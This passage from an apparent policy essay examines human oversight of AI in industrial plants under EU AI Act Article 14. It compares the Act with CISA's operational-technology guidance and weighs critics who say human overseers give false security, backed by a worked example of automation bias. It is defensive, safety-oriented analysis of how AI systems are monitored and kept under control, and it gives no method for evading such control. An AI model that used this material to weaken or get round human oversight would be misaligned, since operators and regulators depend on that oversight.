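Estimates of workload and trust are harder to classify. The guidelines do not say whether mental workload is closer to stress or to fatigue. Trust is a partly emotional attitude, but a system that infers it from whether operators accept advice might not use biometric data. National rules could settle some of these cases, because EU countries are allowed to give workers more protection than the Act does.

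### Advice for plants that use AI now

Until Article 14 applies, plants can use *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. "Operational technology" means the computers and devices that run physical processes.

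The agencies cannot fine a plant for ignoring this advice, but the advice covers more of an operator's working life than Article 14 does. It applies equally to refineries, chemical plants and power stations, regardless of how a supplier describes its product.

| | Article 14 | Guidance from CISA and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | People must be able to override or stop the system | Limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop |
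| Skills | Overseers must be able to understand the system and interpret its output | Keep up manual skills, and practise checking AI against other evidence |
| Fallback | The system must be able to stop in a safe state | Be able to return to conventional automation or manual control |

The agencies are especially cautious about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They write that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments because they can invent plausible but false information. They expect plants to use simpler predictive models near the process and language models mainly in business systems. AI has improved quickly since they wrote this, but their other concerns still apply, because a control system has strict time limits and engineers need to be able to find out why it made a mistake.

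CISA and its partners warn, much as Bainbridge did in 1983, that operators who depend on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Their advice is more practical than Article 14's call for awareness. They suggest that operators learn to check an AI system's output against other sensors and their own senses, and learn what to do when it is wrong, which would have helped at Three Mile Island.

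The guidance also treats false alarms from AI as a safety problem, because they distract operators and add to their mental load. In the agencies' example of a system that predicts generator failures, false alarms must be rare, and each alarm must include enough context for someone to act on it. The agencies also advise considering whether an established technology would do the job before adding AI.

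Falling back to manual control is little help when nobody on the shift has run the unit by hand for years, or when the AI fails during an alarm flood. Conventional automation is the safer fallback in a fast emergency, provided engineers maintain it after the AI replaces it.

### Does requiring a human make AI safer?

Critics argue that laws like the AI Act assume people can oversee AI systems, a task they often do badly. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) cites Ben Green's 2022 work on government algorithms as evidence that people are of limited use as overseers in some applications. It also cites research suggesting that a human supervisor can create a false sense of security. An expert quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly complains that too many people see human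 oversight as a panacea.

False security could make a plant less safe. Suppose that an AI adviser recommends something dangerous in ten of every 1,000 faults. If operators follow 74% of its wrong advice, as the Berlin students did, they will take 7.4 dangerous actions, compared with ten if the software acted alone. But suppose that the company, trusting its operators to catch mistakes, tests the adviser less and its errors double. The operators will then take 14.8 dangerous actions, more than the better-tested adviser would have taken with no overseer. At this 74% rate, oversight stops reducing dangerous actions once it leads the company to accept about 35% more errors.

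More accurate AI may be harder to oversee. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on an online forum, argues that accuracy earns trust and that trusting users detect fewer failures. This agrees with the laboratory evidence on complacency. The post overstates its case when it says that Article 14 does not acknowledge such problems. The article names automation bias, although naming it does little to solve it. Greater accuracy also means fewer errors to catch, so a system can become safer overall even while its overseers get worse at catching them.

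Salgado-Criado suggests that a machine should supervise an AI system if it can do so faster, more cheaply, more reliably and more precisely than a person, and that people and machines should share the work according to their strengths. Plants already do this with automatic trips. He also uses Three Mile Island to show the limits of human oversight, but that case is less clear, because software that relied on the same valve signal would have made the same mistake.

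He also doubts that accountability requires a human overseer. When a lift injures someone, the manufacturer or the maintenance company can be responsible even though nobody was deciding when it should move. He notes the criticism that an overseer can become a scapegoat who shields the company. Operators have reason to worry about this after the Toledo report, which named operators' actions as the cause of the fire.

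These are good arguments against relying on oversight alone, but weaker ones for abolishing the duty. Article 14 makes providers responsible for building systems that people can understand, override and stop. Without those features, an operator who knew that a sensor was wrong might be unable to act. Operators are also most useful in faults that designers did not foresee, which are the hardest for a second piece of software to catch. Besides oversight, the Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, accuracy and robustness, and Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after those are met.

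Regulators could make the duty stricter without changing the law, because Article 14 already requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". They could ask a supplier to report how often working operators reject correct and incorrect recommendations in simulator tests, and require some tests at night or during an alarm flood. If operators usually followed wrong advice, the supplier would have to add an automatic safeguard or limit what the adviser can recommend.
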